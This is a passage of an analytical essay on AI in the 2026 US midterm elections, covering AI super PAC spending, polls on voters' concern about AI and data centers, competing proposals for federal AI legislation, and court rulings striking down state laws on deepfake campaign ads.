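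Tech Oversight argued that campaigns test their messages before spending so much, so more than 130 of them must have had good evidence that this one worked. That is reasonable, but it is evidence only of what campaigns expected, and they didn't all expect the same thing. Operatives in both parties told the New York Post that attacks on data centers were doing poorly with voters. The $60 million was also less than 1% of all ad spending, and most of the ads linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. A voter who responded to them may have wanted a lower electricity bill and had no view about AI.

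Some evidence even suggests that the ads did badly. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, cites an analysis posted on X in which Democrats who emphasized data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than other Democrats. The article suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Another possible explanation, as with AI-generated ads, is that the campaigns that chose this message were in more difficult races.

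Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) tried to measure the effect by rating every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster. Boosters made up 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the morning after the vote, and the article concluded that the members keenest on AI had been the most likely to lose. Supporting that conclusion requires knowing the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. If it was also about 87%, boosters were no more likely to lose than other Republicans. The article also wrote that two of five defeated Republican senators were boosters, "or 60 percent", when two of five is 40%. It seems to have reached 60% by adding Graham because of the donations she received.

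House races in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania were a more direct test of AI policy, as opposed to data centers. Democratic groups ran ads there attacking Republicans for backing a measure in a 2025 vote that would have gutted state AI laws, and Curi reported that challengers had ousted incumbents in all four states. But Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans nationwide, many without such ads.

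A few results counted against the view that voters wanted AI regulated. In June, Representative Blake Moore of Utah, who had not directly opposed a huge proposed data center, won a Republican primary against a state legislator who had tried to make Moore's position on the project a central issue. In California, a wealth tax on billionaires, which technology leaders had paid to defeat, was heading for a loss on the morning after the election. Prominent Democrats, including Governor Gavin Newsom, had also opposed the tax, so the vote was not a clear test of feeling about the industry. The same was true of most of the races that commentators cited as evidence that voters wanted regulation.

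### The record of the AI super PACs

The claim that the AI industry's money lost is about half right, because AI companies and their investors funded both sides. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single federal law that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The other network, Public First, wants binding safety rules, and its nonprofit arm received $40 million from Anthropic. Each network has separate committees for Democrats and Republicans.

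AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses another tracker, which counted $72.3 million, including $44.4 million from groups that favor safeguards or attack the industry. So the supporters of regulation outspent its opponents. *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms* (In These Times, 2026) covers the hundreds of millions of dollars that technology companies and their executives gave to candidates in both parties. Elon Musk alone gave over $400 million, and voters had many reasons besides AI to like or dislike him.

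By Gage's count, Leading the Future entered three competitive general elections. It backed the Republican in each, and all three lost: Graham in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. It spent the most on Graham, $4.8 million according to press reports or $3.2 million according to federal filings. Most of the network's winning candidates ran in safe seats.

A super PAC can make almost any record look good by endorsing safe winners. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, examined the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, whose spokesman boasted of winning 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. About half of its money went to losing candidates. White found the same pattern among AI super PACs.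 A network that loses three close races can raise its success rate to 90% by also endorsing 27 candidates who can't lose. Endorsing safe candidates may still be a sensible use of money if the purpose is to have grateful friends in Congress, but the resulting success rate isn't evidence of what voters want.

A group can also improve its record by attacking candidates who are likely to lose. Gage counts two groups hostile to the AI industry, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, as "11 for 11" in the general election. Both targeted Husted, so the 11 wins were over ten candidates, nine of them Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, whose defeat is the only one the national swing can't explain. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the swing.

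The results for Public First's candidates depended heavily on party. Its four named Democrats won, including Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, who had both sponsored AI laws as state legislators. Four of its five named Republicans lost. In one Florida district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First supported a Republican, who lost.

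Gage names 13 candidates outside the safe seats whom the two networks backed. All the Democrats among them won, and all the Republicans lost except Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, so guessing by party would have been right 12 times. Guessing that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose would have been right only eight times.

The spending was a poor test of opinion about AI because few voters heard about AI from these groups. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the two networks' television and digital ads "largely avoided" the subject.

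It is even harder to say which side won their most expensive fight, a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost narrowly to Micah Lasher. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* pointed out that Lasher also supported regulation, having co-sponsored the same law and called for a pause on data centers. An advocate for AI safety laws told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous.

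### Did 1% of voters care, or 56%?

Buchanan provided the most quoted evidence against a mandate. "AI was literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote," he said of Cygnal's polling after the election. Mills gives neither the sample size nor the exact question, so the figure deserves some caution. "Bottom option" suggests that people chose from a list, and probably that each could choose only one item.

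The figure depends heavily on the format of the question. Other polls produced figures as high as 56%. Lundry compared several of them, and Reason cites another, from NBC in October.

| Poll | What people were asked to do | Share for AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Rate it as a factor in their vote for Congress | 23% crucial, another 33% major |
| AP Voter Poll | Rate it as a factor in their vote | About 25% crucial |
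| NBC, October | Name the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| TrueDot, October | Name the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | Say what drove their vote | 1% |

These results are largely consistent, because people can call several issues crucial but name only one as the most important. Similar shares of people called the issue crucial in the two election polls, and very few chose it in the three polls that asked for a single main issue. In the NBC exit poll, 90% of voters said government corruption was a crucial or major factor and 89% said the same of the cost of living, so the 56% for this issue was fairly low.

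Even 56% is probably too high as a measure of influence. TrueDot randomly split its 1,952 respondents in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said they had. With samples this large, chance can't explain the 24-point gap. Many people evidently agree that an issue mattered if the question implies that it did. The NBC question, at least as Lundry reports it, is closer to the first version.

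When pollsters asked voters to explain the result, the leading answers were about subjects other than AI. Echelon Insights' *November 2026 Verified Voter Omnibus* (2026) found that about nine in ten thought the cost of living, gas prices and the Iran war had contributed to the Republican defeat. In Navigator Research's *A Winning Democratic Focus Attracted New and Old Voters Alike* (2026), a poll of 3,000 midterm voters, people who voted against Republicans described them as "yes men" to Trump who wanted to cut programs that working families need. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) drew on the AP Voter Poll and emphasized exhaustion with Trump himself.

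Data centers were part of the cost of living for many people, and Lundry and Reason's writer disagree mostly about what to call the election. Lundry calls it an affordability election in which data centers were the part voters could see. Reason's writer calls it a data center election because anger about electricity prices fed wider anger about prices. Neither reading has much to do with the safety of AI models.

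If 1% of all voters had switched from Republicans to Democrats because of AI, the Democratic margin would have grown by two points. That could have tipped a few close seats, but it is much too little to explain a 14-point lead in the national House vote. The 1% in Cygnal's poll probably had less effect than that, since many of them must have been Democrats already. But some voters who named prices as their main issue may have blamed them partly on data centers.

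### Strong opinions that don't decide votes

The 1% figure measures priority. Very few Americans would name clean drinking water as the issue that decided their vote, but they would object if a politician proposed to stop testing it. The figure does not show that people are indifferent to AI regulation or undecided about it, and Cygnal's own polls suggest they are neither. When the firm asked after the election which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers. The question assumes that some industry should face a crackdown, and Mills gives no percentages. But in an earlier poll, Cygnal's *National Voter Briefing* (2026), 86%, including a majority of Republicans, supported laws to make AI data centers pay for their own grid connections and equipment.

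The issue may have changed so few votes partly because Democratic and Republican voters agreed on it. Persily said that in the places that restricted data centers "you don't see much of a difference between Democrats and Republicans". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed local data centers. Most of those Republicans voted for Republican candidates anyway. If both candidates in a race promise to be tough on data centers, voters who care a lot about the subject can't use it to choose between them.

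Politicians are more divided than the public on data centers. In Newsweek's ratings, the parties in Congress were close on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 out of 5 and Democrats 1.97. Democrats may have benefited from that gap. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reported a 21-point Democratic advantage on the issue among voters in contested areas. The advocacy group Climate Power commissioned the poll, and the advantage doesn't prove that the issue won Democrats votes.

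The public seems to want more regulation of AI, but the election is not the best evidence for it. The Annenberg survey had found 68% dissatisfied with the government's efforts months earlier, and the figure had not changed since the spring. The election could have shown that politicians who ignore this opinion lose their seats, but outside a few races the evidence for that is weak. Members of Congress may therefore reasonably fear Leading the Future's remaining $20 million more than a majority that votes on other issues.

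Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, was also reluctant to infer a national mandate from the resistance to data centers. He told the Newsweek event that some regions want the investment, and he opposed a nationwide ban. His caution is somewhat more credible because his party stood to gain from claiming a mandate. The voters he had met felt that the world was changing faster than they could control, but they weren't angry about any one thing AI had done. Young union members worried that their jobs would disappear. Asked what policymakers could do for those workers, Mamo said he didn't think "we have a robust policy response set of answers yet".

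## The Cato Institute's three lessons and rival advice to Congress

Other commentators gave the new Congress more definite advice than Andrew Mamo did, ranging from a few narrow rules to a federal agency that would evaluate AI systems before companies could release them. How much of this advice can become law depends largely on what Donald Trump is willing to sign.

### Cato's three lessons

In a 6 November post, Huddleston and Gardner drew separate lessons from AI's role in the election, from its place on the ballot and in voters' decisions, and from the effect of the results on existing policy debates. Evidence about one of these is often little help in understanding the others.

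AI's role in the election is relevant mainly to rules for campaigns. Even if every AI-generated ad had failed, Congress would still have to decide whether to require safety audits of AI companies. In a statement for a Senate forum on AI in elections, Huddleston (2023) urged policymakers to consider the impact of regulation as well as the risks of the technology. The 2026 campaign gives that advice some support, since nobody has shown that AI-generated ads did more damage than ordinary attack ads. But opponents of regulation also need evidence about a rule's effects if they think it would do more harm than the ads.

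On the second lesson, Congress needs to do less in response to the votes against data centers than one might think, because towns were already using their own powers over land and construction. Their residents mostly need the federal government not to override those powers.

The effect on existing policy debates is probably the most important of the three for Congress, because it does not depend on why people voted as they did. Democrats will run the committees and decide which bills reach the floor even if hardly anyone voted Democratic because of AI.

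### Whether a veto leads to light regulation

In a more specific Cato piece about those debates a week later, Londoño wrote that members of the new Congress had an appetite for "heavy-handed" AI regulation, but that any bill would have to survive a veto by an administration that prefers a light touch. He saw this as an opportunity for a law that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. In a May op-ed, he had written that a light touch still lets the government act, as long as it doesn't impose inflexible rules on AI before people know what the technology is good for.

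The veto is a serious obstacle. To override one, Democrats would need the votes of 11 of the 44 Republican senators, or a quarter, and 30 House Republicans, or about one in six. The two undecided districts in Louisiana could lower the House figure only to 28.

But the filibuster would block many strict bills even if Trump signed everything that reached him. The veto matters most for bills that four to ten Republican senators support. A bill with fewer than four normally fails anyway, and one with 11 or more could become law over Trump's veto if enough House Republicans agreed.

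Large Senate majorities on AI are possible. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts and a sponsor of the main bipartisan AI safety bill in the House, recalled in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from the Republicans' One Big Beautiful Bill. But the vote is a poor guide to support for federal regulation. Some senators may have opposed the ban because they wanted strict rules for AI, and others because they wanted Washington to leave the states alone. The second group could easily vote against a new federal agency.

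A veto can also stop a strict law without producing a light one. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (no federal rules) to 10 (a license requirement for every advanced model), Congress wants 8, the president wants 2, and each prefers the outcome closest to its own position. If they fail to agree, the result is 0. The president would sign anything below 4 rather than have no law, and Congress would accept a law just under 4 rather than get nothing. This is the opening Londoño describes, although the law would be almost twice as strict as the president wanted.

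The opening disappears if the president's preferred position is 0, or if Democrats would rather send him a bill at 8, have him veto it and campaign on the veto in 2028. So the argument holds only if the president wants some kind of law and Congress prefers a weak law to a good campaign issue.

Trump's position is hard to place. He dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in September, then signed the accord with AI companies at the end of the month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). That puts the administration close to 0. But it also wants to override state AI laws. Only Congress can do that fully, by passing a federal law,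 and Democrats could demand safety rules in return.

Some members of Congress are also reluctant to regulate AI. In an op-ed his office published before the election, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, urged his party not to slow AI development if it won. He argued that regulation could not stop the technology and that a slowdown would let China write the rules. House leaders can lose 42 Democrats and still pass a bill, but in the Senate a bill needs another Republican vote for every Democrat who objects.

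Londoño's argument works best for a bill that deals only with AI. Congress could instead attach AI rules to a spending or defense bill, which would be much harder for Trump to veto. Franzen listed spending negotiations among the Democratic majority's new powers. According to Trahan, the White House itself tried to put the ban on state laws into a defense bill after the 99–1 defeat, and failed.

### R Street expects hearings instead of a law

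The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a different forecast for the same divided government. In *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), published the day after the election, Adam Thierer predicted that Congress would probably not pass a comprehensive AI law. He expected Democrats to put more effort into investigations and subpoenas than into working with the White House.

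The first part of the forecast about investigations already looks right. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists ten categories of inquiries that lawmakers say they will open, including AI companies, data centers, and ties between the White House and the industry. On 23 November Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department. A committee with a Democratic majority can issue a subpoena without Republican votes or Trump's signature.

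That makes investigations easier than passing laws, but Democrats could do both. A tracker of investigations wouldn't list plans for legislation. Hearings can also produce evidence that helps a bill pass, especially if it embarrasses the bill's opponents.

Nicholas Thielman, another R Street scholar, expected what he called "AI New Deal" proposals to gain support: job training, better unemployment benefits and help with the cost of occupational licenses. He objected that there was no clear evidence that AI had affected the labor market. He would start by getting states to remove barriers to changing jobs, for example by giving federal workforce money only to states that recognize each other's licenses.

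This could help an electrician who moves from Ohio to Texas, but it would do little for programmers, who don't need a license to write software. Mills reported that Nathaniel Persily had met programmers at Stanford who worry about losing their careers to AI. Mamo suggested training and perhaps rules for layoffs caused by AI, but admitted that it is hard to tell when automation has caused a job loss. That difficulty also weakens Thielman's objection, because if employers and researchers can't tell which layoffs AI caused, a lack of clear evidence is only weak evidence that it caused none.

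### State laws and the chance of preemption

Thierer expects the states to legislate where Congress does not. He predicts more laws on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing (prices set by software), and a new group of laws on robots. He also expects state and local governments to attach more conditions to data center permits. He thinks the resulting patchwork of rules will be hardest on small companies that build AI applications, and that it threatens open source AI.

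Thierer had made the case for a national framework in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee in September 2025, arguing that the Constitution gives Congress the lead role in protecting commerce between states. He also quoted the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful", because large companies can get through it and small ones can't. The economic point is sound. If complying with one state's law takes $50,000 in legal work, complying in 20 states costs $1 million, which would barely affect Google but might close a company with ten employees.

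The point applies better to some laws than to others. Trahan's main examples are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law that requires annual independent safety audits. All three concern frontier AI labs, the few companies that build the most advanced models. A small firm that sells a customer service chatbot has more reason to worry about 20 different chatbot laws.

Trahan also argues that the United States has kept its lead in AI despite California's law, because the state still has many of the world's top AI companies. This is some evidence against predictions of an exodus. But the law has been in force only since January, and few large companies would move their headquarters within a year. Where the companies are based also doesn't show whether the law has slightly slowed their research.

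A year earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought Congress probably did not need to preempt state laws broadly, because no state was about to set national policy by itself and most proposals for AI developers concerned transparency. The think tank saw the strongest case for federal rules in model development, a national industry in which the government was building special expertise. States have since done more to regulate model development, as the Illinois audit law shows. That strengthens the case for a single federal standard for frontier models, but it does not justify overriding state laws on rents, chatbots or robots.

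Trahan has supported federal preemption despite her praise for state laws. In June she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The following month Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described the bill's uniform national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

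A member of Congress can, without contradiction, oppose a ban on state laws that puts nothing in their place and still accept preemption as part of a deal for federal rules. With Democrats in control of both chambers, a ban alone has almost no chance of passing, but a deal is possible, particularly if it preempts only state laws on the safety of frontier models and leaves the states free to regulate everything else.

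Such a law would also fit the forecast in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) that the state patchwork will survive but the midterms could bring a federal standard. Thierer could then be right about the states but wrong about Congress, depending on what counts as "comprehensive".

### Three proposals for a federal law

Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, wants Republicans to write Trump's accord into law, which he argued is how the party can win the issue of AI safety by 2028. Currently, a company that has promised outside audits under the accord can abandon them without breaking any law. A statute could make the promise binding, but it would need penalties and somebody to enforce them, and the accord created no regulator.

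Of the proposals, this one best fits Londoño's opening. Trump would find it awkward to veto his own accord, and Democrats might accept it as a first step if it came with enforceable audits. There is still resistance among Republicans. Lau and colleagues reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. But a senator who objects to fast-tracking a bill can still vote for it later, and they blocked these attempts before the party lost nine Senate seats.

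Spicer's reason for the proposal is weaker than the proposal. Republicans lost ground almost everywhere in November, and there is little evidence that AI safety was the cause. The arguments for and against binding audits would be the same if Republicans had won.

At the Newsweek event that Mills covered, Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, said he understood the idea of starting with rules to protect children, but "we need to go big" because time would move very quickly. He wanted product liability rules for AI and a dedicated federal agency able to evaluate systems before deployment. He also suspected that some AI leaders ask for regulation while hoping it won't amount to much.

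Product liability lets people harmed by a defective product claim compensation from its maker. Persily thought existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk. One reason is that nobody could sue after an accident that killed everyone. Another is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would cost $10 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $10 billion, so the threat of lawsuits gives it only a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the accident.

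Persily pointed to two further safeguards, testing before deployment and incident reporting. Tests can reveal a danger before the public is exposed to it, but only if the testers know what to look for. Incident reports can draw attention to dangers the tests missed, as long as the first incidents are small enough to learn from.

Incident reporting already has support in both parties. The July version of the FRONTIER Act included it, along with independent audits and risk assessments, and varied its requirements by developer size. Trahan is revising the bill, and her version would also make companies report near misses, give independent evaluators access inside the largest labs, and let the government order corrective action or pause a model if a developer fails to deal with a catastrophic risk.

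Trahan is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A company might use a model for this work without ever releasing it. Access inside the labs would cover this use, which a test before release could miss.

Penniman's agency would go beyond light-touch regulation if companies needed its approval. Persily's testing would count as light-touch if a company only had to run the tests and publish the results, but not if it had to wait for permission. The July FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to what Londoño seems to want, since it relies on disclosure and outside checks. A power to pause models takes the bill further from that and could lose it some of the Republican votes the earlier version might have attracted.

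### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers could establish, such as whether state laws drive small AI companies out of business, whether AI is reducing the number of entry-level jobs, and whether the companies that signed the accord keep their promises. If researchers found that most signatories had ignored the accord, Spicer and Penniman should both move towards the conclusion that voluntary commitments aren't enough.

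Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on those facts. Londoño and Penniman both start from the speed of AI development but draw opposite conclusions. Londoño worries that Congress will lock in rules before anyone understands the technology's benefits, while Penniman worries that Congress will still be working through a list of issues when the harm occurs. They disagree partly about which mistake would be worse. Congress can repeal a bad rule, though some useful products would be lost first, while a catastrophe could be impossible to reverse. But Liccardo thinks falling behind China could also have consequences for a century, so he would not accept that slowing AI development is the safe mistake.

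How likely a catastrophe is is a question of fact, even if nobody can answer it precisely. But no election result or audit can settle how much people should give up to avoid a 1% chance of one, because that is a question of values.

Trahan tries to settle part of the argument by appealing to the voters, writing that it was "obvious that candidates who promised rules on AI won". Many of them did win, but so did Democrats who made no such promise. In *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) welcomed the success of candidates who favor regulation, but even they called AI's effect on the congressional results unclear.

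### In Congress since the vote

The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so Democrats have spent the weeks since the election mostly making plans and choosing a Senate leader. On 12 November, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced that he would challenge Chuck Schumer of New York for leader. A week later, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men asking for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He wanted outside evaluation of AI systems and clear rules on companies' accountability, and suggested that the Senate consider a ban on recursive self-improvement and a select committee on AI. *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to put guardrails in place quickly.

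According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), Van Hollen replied on 23 November with a promise to advance bipartisan bills requiring independent evaluation of leading AI companies and imposing liability on developers. He also wants to prohibit recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human control, set up a joint committee on AI, and bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress. Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Democrats were working on comprehensive legislation and would "hit the ground running" in January.

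Both candidates are promising the kind of law that Thierer does not expect. They are also competing for their colleagues' votes, and they risk nothing by promising a bill that Trump may veto. Giella cited a count of 16 senators for Schumer, six for Van Hollen, three who opposed Schumer without naming an alternative, and about 31 whose position was unclear.

The contest could affect how AI bills pass as well as what they contain. Popli (2026), in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*, reported that Van Hollen wants to change congressional procedures so that powerful companies can't stall legislation indefinitely. If that ended the filibuster, Democrats could pass an AI bill without any Republican votes in the Senate. They would still need 11 Republican senators to override a veto, so Trump's view of the bill would matter even more than it does now.

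Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, were more concerned about how the next leader would gather advice. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argued in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that Schumer made a serious mistake as majority leader in 2023 by doing much of the Senate's work on AI in private. They had objected at the time to his plan for off-the-record meetings. Huddleston contributed her 2023 statement on elections to one of Schumer's forums, and her written advice, at least, is public.

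## Labels, bans and restraint in campaign advertising

Schumer's forums did not lead to a federal law on AI in campaign ads. Ten days before the midterms, Dale Leal (2026) reported in El País, in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, that no federal rule covered such ads. Two agencies had considered the subject, but neither had adopted a binding rule.

In July 2023 the consumer group Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, for a rule confirming that the ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deliberately deceptive AI content. The commission received more than 2,000 comments and declined in September 2024 to make the rule. It explained in *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) that the ban was "technology neutral" and already applied to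 AI-made media as well as forged signatures. According to AAPC's *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* (2024), a notice from the political consultants' trade association, the commission voted 3 to 1 against a new rule, with two abstentions. The chairman stressed that the explanation was non-binding guidance.

The existing ban is narrow. Candidates and their agents may not damage another candidate by pretending to speak for them, and nobody may pretend to act for a candidate when asking for money. Citizens for Sanity, the nonprofit behind six AI-generated ads about James Talarico, was not a candidate, so the ban would probably not cover its ads unless they asked for donations. It is less clear whether the ban covers Ken Paxton's own ads. They attribute words to Talarico that he did not say, but an ad that openly comes from Paxton does not pretend to come from Talarico's campaign.

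The FEC could not rule on such questions from the spring of 2025 until at least the end of April 2026, because it had fewer than the four members it needs to decide cases. In *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026), Broussard, one of the remaining commissioners, urged the Senate to act on two nominees. NOTUS reported in *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) that the agency had issued no fines in the 2026 fiscal year and might not rule on some current disputes until 2029 or later. A campaign that broke the rule in October therefore faced little risk of a penalty before election day, even if the Senate had confirmed the nominees by then.

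The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed a disclosure rule for AI-generated content in political advertising but had not imposed one when the 2026 campaign began. In May 2024, Del Valle reported for The Verge that the agency's chair wanted advertisers to disclose such content on radio and television. The plan would not have banned AI-generated content or covered streaming. Public Citizen urged the agency to continue with it.

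### What the states required

Axios wrote in October that "election laws haven't kept pace", as quoted in Political Wire's *The AI Attack-Ad Nightmare Is Coming True* (2026). That is truer of federal law than of state law. Twenty state legislatures had already acted when the FEC turned down the petition. By 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted at least 29 states, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). The law firm Wiley Rein found more than 30 in its June survey, *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), possibly because it also counted laws that let people sue over unauthorized use of their face or voice.

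Most of these laws require labels. Colorado and Washington also require a label in the file's metadata, which software can read but viewers don't see. Maryland and Texas ban realistic impersonations intended to deceive voters. In most states the candidate shown in a deepfake can sue to have the ad taken down, but in Maryland only the state can enforce the law. Penalties range from small fines to prison.

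Hawaii's Act 191, passed in 2024, is a useful example because its terms were unusually detailed, although a judge struck it down nine months before the election. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes the main provisions. The law applied from early February of an election year until the general election, to material that met four conditions:

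1. It was an advertisement, meaning that it identified a candidate or ballot question and took a side.
2. It showed a person saying or doing something that the person had not said or done.
3. It would make a reasonable viewer or listener believe that this had really happened.
4. Someone had made it with AI or certain other digital tools.

The distributor also had to be reckless about harming a candidate's reputation or chances, or about changing how people voted. This requirement excluded very little, since attack ads are meant to harm the opponent's chances.

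If Paxton had run his Bible ad in Hawaii, it would clearly have met every condition except the third. As Dale Leal describes the ad, Talarico sits at a desk, apparently rewriting the Book of Genesis to make God nonbinary, and finally draws his own crowned face in crayon. He looks and sounds real, and he had made the remarks before, but many viewers would realize that he had never sat down to rewrite Genesis.

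A sponsor could avoid liability with a disclaimer. In a video, the disclaimer had to stay on the screen from beginning to end, in letters at least as large as any other text. Paxton's notice appeared at the bottom of the screen 20 seconds into the ad, so it would not have been enough. Audio needed a spoken disclaimer at the beginning and the end. Anyone who altered existing footage also had to cite the original. Satirists had no separate exemption and had to use the same disclaimer. Violators faced criminal and civil penalties, and private parties could also sue them.

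### Why judges struck down several of these laws

The main court fight began in California over a video that Christopher Kohls posted in July 2024. In the video, which Kohls labeled a parody, an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it and in September signed two laws on deceptive election content. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, according to their own chronology in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

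One of the laws, AB 2839, restricted deceptive AI content about candidates, election officials and voting equipment. It applied for 120 days before an election, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024), published when Judge John Mendez first blocked the law. Anyone who received such content could sue for damages and legal fees, even if the defendant had only reposted it. Satire was exempt if it carried a label in the required format. Kohls's lawyers said the label would have been too large to fit on his videos.

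Mendez struck the law down for good in August 2025. His opinion, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), starts from the principle that the First Amendment protects even deliberate falsehoods, apart from narrow exceptions such as fraud and defamation. Those exceptions usually require real harm, but AB 2839 covered anything "reasonably likely" to cause it. The law also treated opposing messages differently, because it could prohibit a deepfake that made a candidate look bad but not one that made the same candidate look good.

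A law like that has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must have a compelling interest and must restrict speech as little as possible in pursuing it. Mendez accepted that California had such an interest, citing the fake Biden call in New Hampshire. He rejected the law's method because the state could have relied on fact-checking, public education and existing laws such as defamation. He also held that the compulsory label would "kill the joke".

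Hawaii's law failed for similar reasons on 30 January 2026. The state's own expert had agreed that media literacy helps people recognize deepfakes, and objected mainly that teaching it costs more than a ban. Judge Shanlyn Park replied that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. She also found the law too vague, because speakers had to guess how much risk it allowed and officials could enforce it selectively against views they disliked.

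Both judges objected to much more than the treatment of satire, so Wiley Rein's survey oversimplifies when it attributes both defeats to missing satire exemptions. California did exempt labeled satire. A legislature that only added a better satire exemption could easily lose in court again.

The other California law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to let users report deceptive election posts and then to remove or label those posts. Mendez struck it down because Section 230, a federal law, stops states from treating platforms as the publishers of what their users post. He did not decide whether AB 2655 violated free speech. California appealed, and its opponents replied in March 2026 with Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026). The state has promised not to enforce the law against platforms unless the appeals court overturns the decision, in which case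 the free speech claims would return. Kohls's lawyers still list the case as open.

These decisions did not affect a third California law, AB 2355. It requires political committees to label their AI ads with the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. The law covers only committees' own ads, not everything people post about an election.

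The next ruling came on 16 September, in the middle of the campaign, when Judge Susan Watters blocked Montana from enforcing its AI labelling law against a political committee, Accountability in State Government, and its treasurer, Dan Bartel. The law requires labels on AI-generated ads within 60 days of an election if their makers mean to injure a candidate's reputation or otherwise deceive voters (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). The committee had used AI to add pride flags and preferred pronouns to candidates' photographs on its flyers, and three candidates had complained to the state's campaign regulator. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, reported that the ruling let the committee and Bartel run the ads they had planned for the general election.

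Watters's order protected only the people who had sued. She was following a Supreme Court decision that limits how far such orders can reach, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. For the last seven weeks of the campaign, one committee could therefore run unlabeled AI attack ads while its opponents still had to obey the law.

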